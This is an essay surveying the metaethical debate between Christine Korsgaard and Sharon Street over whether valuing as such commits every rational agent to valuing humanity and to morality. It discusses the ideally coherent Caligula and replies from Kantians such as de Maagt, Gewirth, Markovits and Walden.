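# Sharon Street's case against Kantian constructivism: whether rational agency alone yields substantive morality

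## Korsgaard's argument that every agent must value humanity

Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street, two American philosophers, disagree about whether someone could reason perfectly and still have no reason to be moral. Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, argues that no one could, because anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity, and morality follows from valuing humanity. Street, her former student, accepts much of Korsgaard's account of where reasons come from but holds that valuing as such has no moral content. Their dispute belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

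Moral realists hold that some things are wrong, or worth doing, whatever anyone thinks or cares about. Constructivists reject facts of that kind. They hold that a claim about reasons is true when it follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Korsgaard calls her view "procedural realism," meaning that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, and these procedures do not track moral facts that existed beforehand.

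Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds it inadequate to define constructivism in terms of procedures. She instead defines it in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of a being that takes some things to be valuable or to count as reasons. On her definition, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true when it follows from within that standpoint. People can still be wrong about their own reasons. For example, a man who wants to catch the last train and thinks it leaves at ten, when it leaves at nine, has a reason to hurry that he has not noticed.

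Korsgaard and Street are both constructivists in this sense, but they disagree about how much all practical standpoints have in common. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard hold that some substantive moral conclusions follow from every practical standpoint. Humean constructivists such as Street hold that the content of an agent's reasons depends on the values that agent happens to have.

### From impulse to humanity

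In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures that she expanded into a book in 1996, Korsgaard (1992) begins by asking what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. She calls this the normative question. Explaining how people acquire their moral beliefs does not answer it. Someone who must give up his heart's desire to do what is right wants to know why he should, and an explanation based on upbringing or biology may leave him unmoved. In her view, realism does not help him either. Realists say that there are facts about what we must do, but we believe in such facts only if we already trust morality's claims, and he no longer does. Korsgaard therefore looks for the answer in the structure of the agent's own mind.

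1. Human beings can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them.
2. For an agent who has stepped back, the impulse alone no longer settles what to do. The agent needs a reason.
3. An impulse counts as a reason when the agent can endorse it under some practical identity, that is, a description under which she values herself, such as parent, citizen or friend.
4. An agent may lose or give up any particular identity of this sort, but she cannot give up the need for some identity or other. That need comes from her humanity, the capacity to reflect on impulses and choose ends for reasons.
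5. She can treat her particular identities as giving her reasons only if she thinks it matters that a being with this need lives up to its identities.
6. So anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity.

Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, illustrates the argument with a father who wants to buy his daughter a toy. On Korsgaard's account, an animal that wants something goes after it, but the father can stop and ask whether buying the toy is a good idea. His desire to buy it can't answer that question, because the desire is what he is questioning. He could answer that the toy would make his daughter happy and he is her father. This gives him a reason because he values himself as a father. Biological fatherhood alone would not be enough, since many men have children and feel no call to buy them anything.

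He can then ask why he should go on thinking of himself in that way. He cannot answer that fathers do good things such as buying toys, because those things give him reasons only if he already values being a father. If he answers that he is also a husband, he can ask the same question about being a husband. Korsgaard thinks the questions stop only when he reaches his identity as an animal that has to see itself under some description in order to act. He cannot think his way out of being such an animal, since thinking about who to be is what such an animal does. If he believed that it did not matter whether creatures like him lived up to their identities, neither fatherhood nor any other identity would give him reasons, and he would have no reason to buy the toy or do anything else. But he does act, so he must think that it matters. Korsgaard concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true,"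 though she still has to explain what he owes to other people.

This is a transcendental argument, a form that philosophers associate with Kant. It starts from something the sceptic can hardly deny, here that people act for reasons, and works back to what must hold for that to be possible. In a well-known objection, Barry Stroud pointed out in 1968 that such arguments may show only what we must believe, which could still be false. Korsgaard openly moves from what we must believe to what is true. Having argued that we must find ourselves valuable, she writes, in a passage that Stern quotes from the 1996 book, "Therefore, of course, we are valuable." She defends this step by comparing value to colour. An observer who opened someone's skull would not find the colours that person sees, only an explanation of why he sees them. Similarly, value shows up only from within the standpoint of a creature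 that values. This defence is available to a constructivist but not to a realist, so the argument is only as strong as Korsgaard's case against realism, which Stern grants her for the sake of discussion.

Some critics deny that people who question their identities must eventually appeal to their humanity. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, imagines Miguel, a physician, patriot and Catholic, who hears a new priest preach against euthanasia and nationalism. Six months later, Miguel has lost his faith. He has judged his Catholic identity by his identities as a physician and a patriot, without asking what he has reason to be simply as a rational agent. Korsgaard could call this a poor way to reflect, but to establish that valuing humanity is a condition of valuing anything else, she has to show that reflecting this way is impossible.

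Stern agrees that the regress is weaker than it looks, and proposes a version of the argument that avoids it by relying more heavily on the rejection of realism. If realism is false, no particular identity has value in itself. Being a father can then matter to the father only because it gives him a life with reasons in it, and in caring about having such a life, he values himself as a rational agent. This version is also more exact about what the agent has to value. If the agent only had to think that he was important, Satan could follow the same steps and conclude that devilishness is valuable. In Stern's version, Satan can conclude only that he must value his rational nature.

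Even if every agent must value humanity, there is a further question of how much. Brown points out that an identity one cannot escape need not be the one that matters most. In a footnote to the lectures, Korsgaard denies any implication that the laws of morality always override the others. She took a stronger position later, when G. A. Cohen put to her the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. She replied that the man's obligation to be a good person is deeper than his obligation to the code. The six steps do not establish that ranking. In *Valuing humanity*, Stern and Watts (2019) argue on behalf of Søren Kierkegaard that Korsgaard goes too far in giving humanity absolute value, but that her argument cannot work unless she does.

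### From one's own humanity to other people's

Even if the father accepts the argument so far and values his own humanity, nothing yet follows about the shopkeeper who sells him the toy. Korsgaard acknowledges this gap, and it leads her to draw a distinction that Kant did not. In her terms, the categorical imperative requires an agent to act only on principles he could will as laws, while the moral law requires him to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist can obey the categorical imperative by making his own interest his law. He can also value his own humanity and still cheat the shopkeeper, because consistency requires him to grant only that the shopkeeper's humanity matters to the shopkeeper as his own does to him.

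Korsgaard tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language whose words referred to something incommunicable in principle. If a person uses "S" for a sensation that she can identify only by her inclination to say "S", she can never apply the word wrongly, and a word that nobody can misapply has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons also involve the possibility of error, since people can fail to do what they have reason to do. A reason therefore requires two parties, one to lay down the law and one to obey it or not. Within a single person, these are the self that thinks and the self that acts. But whatever allows a person to bind herself in this way must also allow somebody else to bind her.

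Korsgaard uses everyday examples. If you call out to someone by name, she then has to ignore you to walk on. Or suppose that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You see that you would resent it as well as dislike it, and that you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. To follow this thought, you have to see yourself as one person among others, and you must then admit that the stranger's objection binds you as yours would bind your tormentor.

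Few philosophers have accepted this part of the argument. John Skorupski and Thomas Nagel, whose replies Stern reports, object that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people can understand them. Two bidders at an auction each see why the other raises the bid, but neither acquires a reason to help the other win. Korsgaard has shown that reasons must be communicable, but her argument needs more than that. She anticipates the complaint that she is only describing how easily people give in to one another, and replies that to hear someone's words as words is already to acknowledge him as someone. But a torturer who asks where it hurts also understands the answer, and does not treat it as a reason to stop. de Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, also thinks the publicity argument fails, and finds another of her arguments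 more promising, though not successful in the form she gives it.

### Whether the source of value must have value

One can question the step from needing an identity to valuing one's own humanity, even without considering other people. Even if nothing would be valuable without creatures to value it, it does not follow that those creatures are themselves valuable. A beating heart, for example, is a condition of every pleasure a person has, but it is not itself a pleasure. Skorupski asks why there might not be valuable things to do even if humanity is worthless. Allan Gibbard wonders why someone could not regard the power of reflective choice as a burden.

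Stern makes the best case for the step by imagining a man who thinks his own life utterly worthless and is looking at a piece of chocolate cake. The cake is not good in itself, and he does not think himself worth benefiting, so he seems to have no reason to eat it. This is persuasive about cake, because the point of eating it is to benefit the eater. It is much less persuasive about a toy for one's daughter, because a father who despises himself can still want her to be happy.

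Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers the objection without relying on the general principle that a condition of all value must itself have value. She asks what it is to value a person. People show that they value poetry by writing it, reading it or writing scathing reviews of doggerel. They show that they value a person by treating that person's interests and choices as worth promoting, or at least by not interfering with them. An agent who pursues something only because it is in her interest treats her own interests as worth promoting, so she values herself, even if she denies it. She does not have to infer her value from her role as the source of other values.

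That answers the objection as stated, because the argument no longer infers the value of a condition from the value of what depends on it. The problem is the phrase "for no further reason". The father buys the toy because it will make his daughter happy, and he need not think of her happiness as an interest of his. Korsgaard can reply that nothing is good in itself, so her happiness gives him a reason only because it matters to him. But this is a theory about where his reason comes from, and he could accept all of it while thinking that he himself doesn't matter. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reports a similar objection from Andrea Sangiovanni, who separates our reasons for calling something good from a theory of what valuing is.

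Where an agent does pursue his own interests for their own sake, the answer succeeds, but it establishes very little. Valuing yourself in this sense means taking your own ends seriously enough to act on them, which even a tyrant does. Korsgaard tries to establish more by distinguishing a valuable property from a normative standing, a status that gives its holder certain rights and powers. A woman who prizes her intelligence as a property might conceivably care nothing for anyone else's, but if she claims a vote because she is a citizen, she cannot deny that other citizens have one too. Korsgaard reads Kant as treating humanity like citizenship. On this reading, to choose an end is to cast a vote on what will happen, and anyone who claims that vote as a human being must grant it to every other human being. If this worked, it would show that the father must value the shopkeeper's humanity if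 he values his own, without relying on Wittgenstein.

She concedes that one might raise many concerns about whether it does. The main one is that a voter makes a claim on other people, and it is not clear that everyone who chooses does so. According to Korsgaard, when we choose an end we expect others not to interfere and even to help us when we need it. Most people probably do expect this. But someone who only wants to get his way can treat interference as an obstacle, like bad weather, without thinking that anyone has wronged him. He can set ends, work out the means and act without claiming any right that he would then have to extend to others.

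## Street's argument that valuing as such has no moral content

Street agrees with Korsgaard that valuing has a structure, and that someone who departs from it too far is not really valuing anything. She thinks this structure demands consistency and a willingness to take the means to one's ends, but nothing moral. She makes her case in three papers. "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) sets out her theory of reasons and the standards that come with valuing. "What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?" (2010) explains how little she thinks follows from those standards alone. "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012) contains her direct argument against Korsgaard.

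### Standards that come with valuing

In the 2008 paper, Street defines a fact as a reason for an agent, A, to do something if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons." Guardo quotes this definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*.

Street illustrates the idea with two simple organisms, an example that Greif (2025) recounts in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*. One values only its survival, and the other values only its own death. Neither is mistaken, because neither has another value to check this one against. If each comes across a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous, the first has a reason to leave the plant alone and the second has a reason to eat it.

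Street distinguishes restricted constructivism from thoroughgoing constructivism, which she also calls metaethical constructivism. Restricted views explain why some judgments about reasons are correct by testing them against other judgments that they leave unexplained, so a realist could still be right about those. The political philosopher John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and he assumed that people are free and equal. Thoroughgoing constructivism takes no particular value for granted. It begins with an account of what valuing involves, whatever one values. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) quotes the passage in which Street calls this account a "formal characterization" of the practical standpoint.

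But if the theory assumes no values, it is unclear what the scrutiny consists of. Street answers with an example. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she knows that she can only do so by plane. At the same moment, with all of this clearly in mind, she judges that she has no reason whatsoever to board one. Street argues that she has not really judged that she must get to Rome, though most people would call her irrational. In the same way, a "parent" who has never had children is not a parent at all, rather than a bad one.

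Suppose instead that the traveller does not realise she can only get to Rome by plane. She can then sincerely judge both that she must get there and that she has no reason to fly. On Street's view she is making an ordinary mistake, like the man who thought his train left at ten. By judging that she must get to Rome, she committed herself to whatever getting there requires, so her own judgement gives her a reason to board the plane. Street thus has a standard that people can fail to meet, and she reaches it without assuming that going to Rome, or anything else, is worthwhile.

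Merely wanting something does not hold a person to this standard. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, retells Street's example of a man who will die unless surgeons amputate his diseased leg. He can want to live and also want to keep the leg. But if he understands his situation and judges that he has conclusive reason to live, he cannot also judge that he has no reason to have the operation.

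### The ideally coherent Caligula

The Rome example also provides a test for Korsgaard's claim that valuing anything involves valuing humanity. If she is right, someone who knowingly denies that humanity has any value does not actually value anything, just as the traveller does not actually judge that she must get to Rome.

Street's counterexample is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom she takes from Allan Gibbard's "Morality as Consistency in Living," a 1999 essay on Korsgaard's lectures. Named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, this Caligula values the suffering of others above everything else. He has his facts right, takes the necessary means, and gives up whatever would get in the way. None of his other values conflicts with torture. Unlike the traveller who sees no reason to board the plane, he seems to value something and to value it competently. Street mentions him in the 2008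 paper and discusses him at greater length in the 2012 one. She accepts that he is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people.

In the 2010 paper, Street says that substantive reasons cannot be derived from the formal features of valuing alone. In a footnote that Schwartz and Velasco discuss, she explains that the nature of valuing entails only a conditional claim, that anyone with a certain set of values, probably including a love of stamp collecting, has reason to add to their stamp collection. To conclude that a man named Ben has this reason, we must add that he loves stamps. Likewise, Ann has reason to buy a calculator because she values counting blades of grass above all else. The conditional claim is just as true if we replace the love of stamps with a love of cruelty.

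People can imagine things that turn out to be impossible, so imagining Caligula does not prove that such an agent is possible. Korsgaard also never said that the commitment to humanity was obvious. Caligula might be committed to valuing humanity without realising it, as the traveller is committed to flying before she finds out about the planes. But the traveller's commitment to reaching Rome commits her to flying because there is no other way to get there. Korsgaard needs a similar connection between valuing suffering and valuing humanity, and her regress of practical identities was supposed to supply it. The Caligula example does not refute that argument, but it shows that she needs it, since nothing in the ordinary idea of valuing rules him out.

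Street ties a person's reasons to that person's own standpoint, not to the standpoint of whoever is talking about him. Accepting Caligula therefore means accepting that he has no reason to stop, even when his victims say he does. They have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from their own values. Greif further concludes that Caligula's conduct would be right. This follows only if all claims about right and wrong are claims about the agent's own reasons, an assumption Greif attributes to Street. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept her theory of reasons and still call the torture wrong, though Caligula would have no reason to care.

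Street does not expect many people to be like Caligula. Human beings have a great deal in common, and most have values that give them reason to treat others decently. But she argues that this agreement rests on "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances" (quoted in Guardo), so creatures with a different history might not share these values.

Street has since looked for another way to say that cruel people are missing something. The Bates Student, in *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"*, reports a talk in which she imagined someone called Sadie, who finds an injured hiker's pain amusing and wants to make it worse. Drawing on Buddhist and other meditative traditions, Street suggested that Sadie may be wrong about where she herself is, because in one sense she is as present in the hiker as in her own body. That would be a mistake about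 what a self is, so Street can still hold that Sadie's values are compatible with being an agent.

### What "must" means in "you must value humanity"

Street uses the example of Caligula to challenge Korsgaard's conclusion, and in the 2012 paper she also objects to Korsgaard's argument for it. She considers only the claim that agents must value their own humanity, leaving aside whether they must value anyone else's, but she intends the objection to apply to Kantian constructivism in general.

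Street argues that the sentence "If you are an agent, you must value humanity" could mean two things. It could state a substantive normative truth, that every agent has a reason to value humanity whatever else that agent values. A constructivist can't assume this, as a realist could, because the argument was supposed to show how this reason arises from the agent's own standpoint. Or it could state a conceptual truth, like "To be a parent, one needs to have children," which gives nobody a reason to have children. Similarly, something that took nothing to be a reason would not be an agent, but it would have no reason to start doing so.

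The objection applies to Korsgaard's step from needing some practical identity to endorsing that need. Street would say that if the need means only that a being with no practical identity would not count as an agent, it describes what an agent is but gives her no standard to live up to. The agent also cannot set aside all her values and then ask whether she ought to have any. Street's 2008 paper calls it a mistake to ask whether a judgment about reasons is correct without at least implicitly referring to other judgments. A father who wonders whether he should go on seeing himself as a father can consult his other values, but if he tries to suspend them all at once, he has no standpoint from which to answer.

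The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, however, because Street's own Rome example relies on a conceptual truth. Judging that one must get to Rome includes seeing some reason to take the necessary means. That truth alone gives nobody a reason to fly, but the traveller has one because she judges that she must get to Rome. Korsgaard could say the same about humanity. If valuing humanity were part of valuing anything, every agent would already value it, and on a constructivist theory every agent would have reasons that reflected this. So the conceptual reading fails only if valuing humanity is not part of valuing as such, and Street's evidence that it is not is the example of Caligula. Kantians start from this parallel when they answer her by appealing to the instrumental principle, which requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends or give the ends up.

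Street's dilemma resembles a better-known objection by David Enoch, a moral realist, in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Enoch grants for the sake of argument that being an agent commits a person to certain things. He then imagines someone who concedes that he may not count as an agent without those commitments, but asks why he should be one. This person is happy to be a "shmagent", who is like an agent but lacks the commitments. Enoch thinks it is not enough to reply that nobody can escape being an agent, because someone who can't stop playing a game may still have no reason to care about winning it. He concludes that the commitments of agency matter only if we have a reason to be agents.

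Street does not ask for a reason to occupy the practical standpoint, because she thinks reasons arise only within it and so the demand makes no sense. She disagrees with Korsgaard about what one finds within that standpoint. Enoch's objection threatens Street as well, so anyone who uses it against Korsgaard has to give up Street's theory too. Someone who sees no reason to board the plane could accept that she does not count as judging that she must get to Rome, as long as she can keep doing something very similar.

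### Whether Street avoids substantive assumptions

Street's complaint about Korsgaard would be weaker if Street had built her own values into her account of valuing, but she denies doing so. In 2008 she writes that her theory "smuggles no substantive normative assumptions into its definiens," the part of a definition that states the meaning. In the 2010 paper she describes her method as descriptive, and she relies only on intuitions about what we would recognise as a case of valuing.

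Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, challenges this in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout. In the Rome example, the traveller judges that she must get to Rome, and a plane is the only way. It follows that by her own lights she has a reason to board one. Street concludes that she does have a reason to board one. Berker is prepared to accept that the concept of judging guarantees the first claim, but he denies that it guarantees the second. Suppose she judges that her brother must get to Rome. The concept of judging equally guarantees that by her lights he has a reason to board a plane, yet he may have no reason to go anywhere. Something besides the concept must therefore explain why her judgments have authority over her own reasons but not over his. Berker thinks it is a substantive view about where reasons come from.

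He is right that the last step needs support. Street can reply that constructivism supports it and that she has independent arguments for constructivism. Her main one is that realists cannot explain how creatures shaped by natural selection came to know moral facts that hold independently of them. But constructivism would then be more than a description of what valuing involves. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014), Berker notes that Street regularly treats her theory as itself a normative truth, which depends on people's values like any other. If so, there might be a valuer whose values do not support constructivism.

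In 2016 Street argued that constructivism follows from every practical standpoint. If so, constructivism would be the one conclusion about reasons that all valuers share, including Caligula. Guardo objects that her argument depends on ordinary standards for choosing between scientific hypotheses, such as a preference for simpler ones. Street holds that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint, and someone could reject those standards and still have beliefs. If Guardo is right, Street cannot show that even constructivism follows from every standpoint.

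This does little to help Korsgaard, because she and Street share the assumption Berker has exposed, at least as Street understands her.

A different problem arises when a person's values conflict. Berker discusses the case of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She is fatally allergic to peanuts and doesn't know that the chili contains them. If a conclusive reason to pursue an end always came with a conclusive reason to take the necessary means, Beth would have conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to.

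Street resolves the conflict in favour of the deeper judgment. How deep a judgment goes depends on how strongly the agent holds it and how close it lies to the centre of her web of judgments about reasons. Beth's wish for a long life supports almost everything else she plans to do, so on Street's view she should leave the chili. Berker does not accept that either the rule that depth settles conflicts or this way of measuring depth is part of what it is to value something. Street anticipated this objection in note 45 of the 2008 paper, where she says that giving priority to the deeper judgment does not express a substantive value. She argues that the question is what reasons this agent has, as opposed to someone else, and that in an important sense the agent is to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. Berker replies that holding that people's reasons depend on their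 identity in this sense requires a further substantive judgment.

Berker has the stronger argument, as an example of Greif's shows. Joe cares more about his health than about smoking, but he reasons from the pleasure of smoking and concludes that he need not worry about living longer. He reasons badly, but he still values things. The traveller who sees no reason to board the plane was supposed to have failed even to judge, and nobody would say that of Joe. Besides, if valuing required people to rank their values correctly, they could never underestimate how much something mattered to them, and Street wants to allow that they can.

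Depth does not settle every conflict either. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Both judgments are shallow, and neither is more truly hers. Since they flatly contradict each other, Street would have to say that the diner has not genuinely made either. The diner then seems to have no reason to order either dish, although both would make a good lunch.

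These are serious difficulties for Street's account of what ordinary, conflicted people have reason to do. They matter less to her argument against Korsgaard, because the ideally coherent Caligula has no conflicts to resolve. Her answer in note 45 may be a bigger problem for her. It says that reasons follow what is most central to who the agent is, which is close to Korsgaard's idea that reasons come from practical identities, some deeper than others. Korsgaard would add that humanity is the deepest. Street then has to deny this, and we can't tell which of them is right from the bare concept of valuing.

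Berker also charges Street with misreading Korsgaard. Street presents herself and Korsgaard as thoroughgoing constructivists who disagree only about whether the categorical imperative, and the moral conclusions Korsgaard draws from it, withstand scrutiny from every standpoint. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* notes a difference that lends the charge some support. For Street, judgments about reasons create reasons, while for Korsgaard acts of willing do. On Street's definition, Caligula makes no mistake as long as his judgments cohere. Korsgaard could admit that they do and still find fault with his willing, since she thinks that to will something is to make a law for oneself. His coherence would then count for less against her than Street supposes. Street's 2012 dilemma would survive, because it does not rely on the 2008 definition. If Korsgaard says that anyone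 who wills must value humanity, Street can ask whether this gives a reason to value it or only describes what willing is.

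## Kantian replies to Street

According to Street's dilemma, the claim that every agent must value humanity either states a reason that holds regardless of what agents value or only describes what an agent is. In a 2019 reply, Sem de Maagt proposes a third reading, on which the "must" comes from the agent's own pursuit of ends. Other Kantians defend the step from freedom to universal law, or change the account of reasoning and agency. Each of these replies must answer the case of the ideally coherent Caligula.

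### Means that every agent needs

Someone who wants a drink and can get only water has a reason to drink the water. She loses that reason if she decides she would rather be thirsty. But whatever she wants to do, she has to be alive to do it, and changing her ends doesn't change this. De Maagt argues that every agent therefore has a reason to want to be alive. He calls this a categorical instrumental reason. It is instrumental because it concerns a means, and categorical because it does not depend on which ends the agent has.

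De Maagt attacks Street's premise that a conceptual truth about agents gives nobody a reason. The premise holds for "To be a parent, one needs to have children," which gives even parents no reason to do anything. The instrumental principle may be a conceptual truth too, but anyone with a goal can use it to work out what to do. Street relies on it herself in the Rome example. De Maagt concludes that she must either reject the instrumental principle and lose her theory of reasons, or accept it and stop calling Kantian constructivism incoherent. He thinks Humeans should become either Kantians or sceptics about all reasons.

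This goes too far, because Kantian constructivism could be coherent and still yield nothing moral. De Maagt admits that his example, in which a man who wants to kill himself has a reason to stay alive only until he has done it, is trivial on its own. The man may not have even that reason. One of Street's two simple organisms values only its own death, and it has to be alive to eat the poisonous plant. But if it is already dying of something else, it has no reason to keep itself alive until it reaches the plant. An agent must be alive to act, but that does not make staying alive a means to everything it might want.

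De Maagt suggests extending the list of necessary means to include some freedom and perhaps a legal order in which nobody is subject to another person's will. Caligula would agree that he needs freedom but not that he needs such a legal order, because he needs only that nobody have power over him. The longer list gives him more reasons to look after himself, and he values his own agency only as a means, as he values his instruments of torture. De Maagt accepts that duties to other people require a further argument.

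Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, offered an argument from rational agency to morality in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. Beyleveld reconstructs it in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* using two agents, Albert and Brenda.

1. Albert acts for a purpose, so he values that purpose enough to pursue it.
2. He has to accept the instrumental principle, or he does not understand what it is to pursue a purpose.
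3. Whatever his purposes, he needs certain things to act at all or to have much chance of success. They include life, health, food, shelter, freedom of action and accurate information. He must therefore hold that he ought to defend his possession of them.
4. He cannot keep them if Brenda takes them away, so he must hold that she ought not to do so against his will. That amounts to claiming a right to them.
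5. He must hold that he has this right simply because he is an agent.
6. Brenda is also an agent, so he must grant her the same right.

Gewirth's argument from the sufficiency of agency supports the fifth step. If Albert says that he has the right because he is emperor, he implies that he would not have it if he lost the throne. But he would still be an agent, and the earlier steps require any agent to claim the right, so he cannot make it depend on the throne. De Maagt finds that Korsgaard used the same kind of argument in a 1986 paper and again in recent work, where she does not rely on the publicity of reasons.

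Caligula should reject the fourth step, for a reason the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave in 1985 when discussing an argument similar to Gewirth's. Williams accepted that if agency alone gives Albert a right, it gives Brenda one too, but he denied that Albert has to claim a right. Albert's need for freedom gives him a reason to resist interference, but it doesn't necessarily give Brenda a reason not to interfere, and Albert may decline to say anything about rights.

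Beyleveld agrees that this defeats the argument Williams considered, but denies that Gewirth made that argument. On his reading, Albert generalises from a commitment he cannot give up without denying that he is an agent, rather than from something he happens to want.

This strengthens the third step, but the commitment there is still about what Albert ought to do. For Street, what Brenda ought to do depends on Brenda's standpoint. Caligula can say that he has every reason to stop his assassins without supposing that they have any reason to spare him. If he generalises from that, he must grant what he already knew, that his victims have every reason to resist him.

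### From one's own law to a law for everyone

Korsgaard's 2024 paper *How We Can Be Free* discusses Kant and does not mention Street, but it contains material for a reply. Street thinks that valuing involves the instrumental principle but not moral principles, whereas Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle and the categorical imperative have the same source.

Kant thought that the categorical imperative needed a special justification but hypothetical imperatives did not. An imperative such as "you ought to exercise" is hypothetical because it applies only to people who have set themselves an end such as health, and Kant thought their interest in that end explained how the imperative could move them. Korsgaard thinks he was mistaken. She argues that people can want to be healthy without having decided to do anything about it, and that the decision, not the desire, gives them a reason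 to exercise. She also argues that the general principle behind such imperatives, that one must take the means to the ends one wills, applies to every agent, whatever that agent's ends, and so is not itself hypothetical.

In her view, both principles follow from the fact that to act is to cause something. Agents make their actions effective by taking the means to their ends, and they make the effects their own by acting on a law they have chosen. She finds the argument for the categorical imperative in the third section of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*.

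1. A rational will must act under the idea of freedom, because it cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does.
2. The will is a kind of cause, so it must have a law by which it determines what to do.
3. Since nothing outside the will can determine that law, the will must be its own law.
4. A will bound by no other law is bound only by principles that are laws because of their universal form.
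5. The categorical imperative tells us to conform to such principles, so it is the law of a rational will.

The fourth step depends on an argument about what a categorical imperative could contain. Suppose the only reason we must not make false promises is that God forbids them. The rule would then bind only those who have to obey God. A law that binds all rational beings cannot depend on another law in this way. Kant infers that only its universal form can make it a law.

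The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Caligula has a law of his own, to cause as much suffering as he can, and he follows it without exception. It is unclear why his law must also be a law for everyone else. Markovits and Walden (2018), in *Kantian Constructivism*, give the best answer available to Kant. They argue that causes obey laws, so a free will must obey a law that covers free wills in general. The highest principle of such a will must therefore describe how every rational creature freely acts. It can't specify a response to zucchini, or to Schubert's *Trout Quintet*, because not every rational creature cares about such things. Only a principle that mentions no particular object could cover them all.

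But a law can be universal and still apply only to things of a certain kind. Iron and copper melt at different temperatures, but both melt according to physical laws. Caligula's conduct could likewise follow a law about agents who value what he values. A Kantian will say that those values come from outside his will, because he merely finds his inclinations in himself. Street need not accept this, since she identifies the agent with what he values most deeply. If she is right, Caligula has no will separate from his values, so they can't come from outside it. The fourth step therefore depends on a conception of the will that Street rejects.

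Korsgaard acknowledges much of this gap. She says that Kant still had to prove "the connection between autonomy and morality", by showing that the principles we should treat as our own laws are those we would treat as laws for anyone in our circumstances. She cites her 2009 book *Self-Constitution* for arguments for the resulting view, but in this paper she says only what follows if the connection holds. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that even if her earlier arguments show that to act is to try to act autonomously, they do not show that someone who takes her direction from outside herself acts wrongly.

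Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant did not hold the view she recommends. She quotes *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, where he imagines that "the most rational being of this world" might reflect perfectly well on its ends and means without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. Kant thought that human beings find the moral law within themselves, but that they could not get it by reasoning about how to satisfy their inclinations. On that last point he is closer to Street than to Korsgaard.

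Korsgaard can also challenge Caligula with her view that the instrumental principle gives people a reason to take the means only when both the means and the end are morally permissible. If so, Caligula has no reason even to sharpen his knives. But this assumes that morality already binds him. A Kantian who relies on it also has to give up de Maagt's reply, which, as de Maagt notes, conflicts with Korsgaard's view because it requires the instrumental principle to create reasons whether or not the end is good.

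### Building other people into reason

Julia Markovits disputes Street's claim that the standards of valuing are undemanding. She agrees that reason governs only how a person's ends fit together, but she thinks that fitting them together properly requires valuing humanity. As she and Walden present the argument, I take myself to have reason to pursue the ends I choose, but I would have no reason to if I had not chosen them. I must therefore think that my capacity for rational choice gives them their worth. I am then supposed to conclude that this capacity has unconditional value, in me and in everyone else.

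Rae Langton has been tempted to call this argument "a chain of non sequiturs." One gap, also found in Korsgaard's version, is that the source of something's value need not itself be valuable.

Markovits's defence starts with a man who does everything, including flossing his teeth every day, for no further reason. He has broken no rule about means and ends, but his values seem arbitrary because none of them supports any other. Most people floss because they value healthy teeth, and they value healthy teeth because they want to avoid pain. Markovits thinks we are under rational pressure to continue this chain until we reach something that explains why all our ends matter. Humanity can explain this, and also why morality takes priority, because it makes no sense to sacrifice the source of an end's value for the sake of that end.

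Derek Parfit, a British moral realist, objected that someone who cares only about his stamp collection has more unified desires than someone who cares about truth, beauty and the future of mankind, but is not more rational for it. Markovits and Walden reply that an agent's ends must also be justifiable to other people, and to the agent if his tastes change. Stamp collecting as a sole end fails this test. Happiness is easier to justify, but many people value things that make no one happy. If the capacity to value is the source of value, everyone's ends can count unless they conflict with respect for persons.

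Caligula is like the stamp collector, except that his values are worse. They fully support one another, and he sees no need to justify them to anyone. Markovits and Walden recognise that their argument is vulnerable here. They imagine Clarissa, who accepts that her own humanity is the source of her values but asks why she should say the same of anyone else's humanity. She does not seem to need to do so to bring order to her own values.

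To answer Street, Markovits and Walden propose that reasoning is by its nature a joint activity in which every rational creature takes part. On their view, reason frees people from instinct by letting them step back from their own point of view. Someone who regards a judgement as reasonable therefore thinks it would survive scrutiny from other points of view, including those of actual people. When she reasons alone, she is simulating a conversation with them. Markovits and Walden add that people who do something together owe each other a certain respect. A person who bakes a cake with a friend, for example, has to take the friend's opinions into account. If reasoning is a joint activity of this kind, everyone who reasons must recognise that other people can make claims on her.

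If this were true, Caligula could not reason about what to do while ignoring his victims' objections. But he can learn from other points of view without giving anyone a say in his decision. A general planning an attack has to imagine how the enemy sees the battlefield to plan well, but he isn't trying to justify the attack to them. Markovits and Walden could say that the general and Caligula are only calculating, but then it is unclear why either needs to do more.

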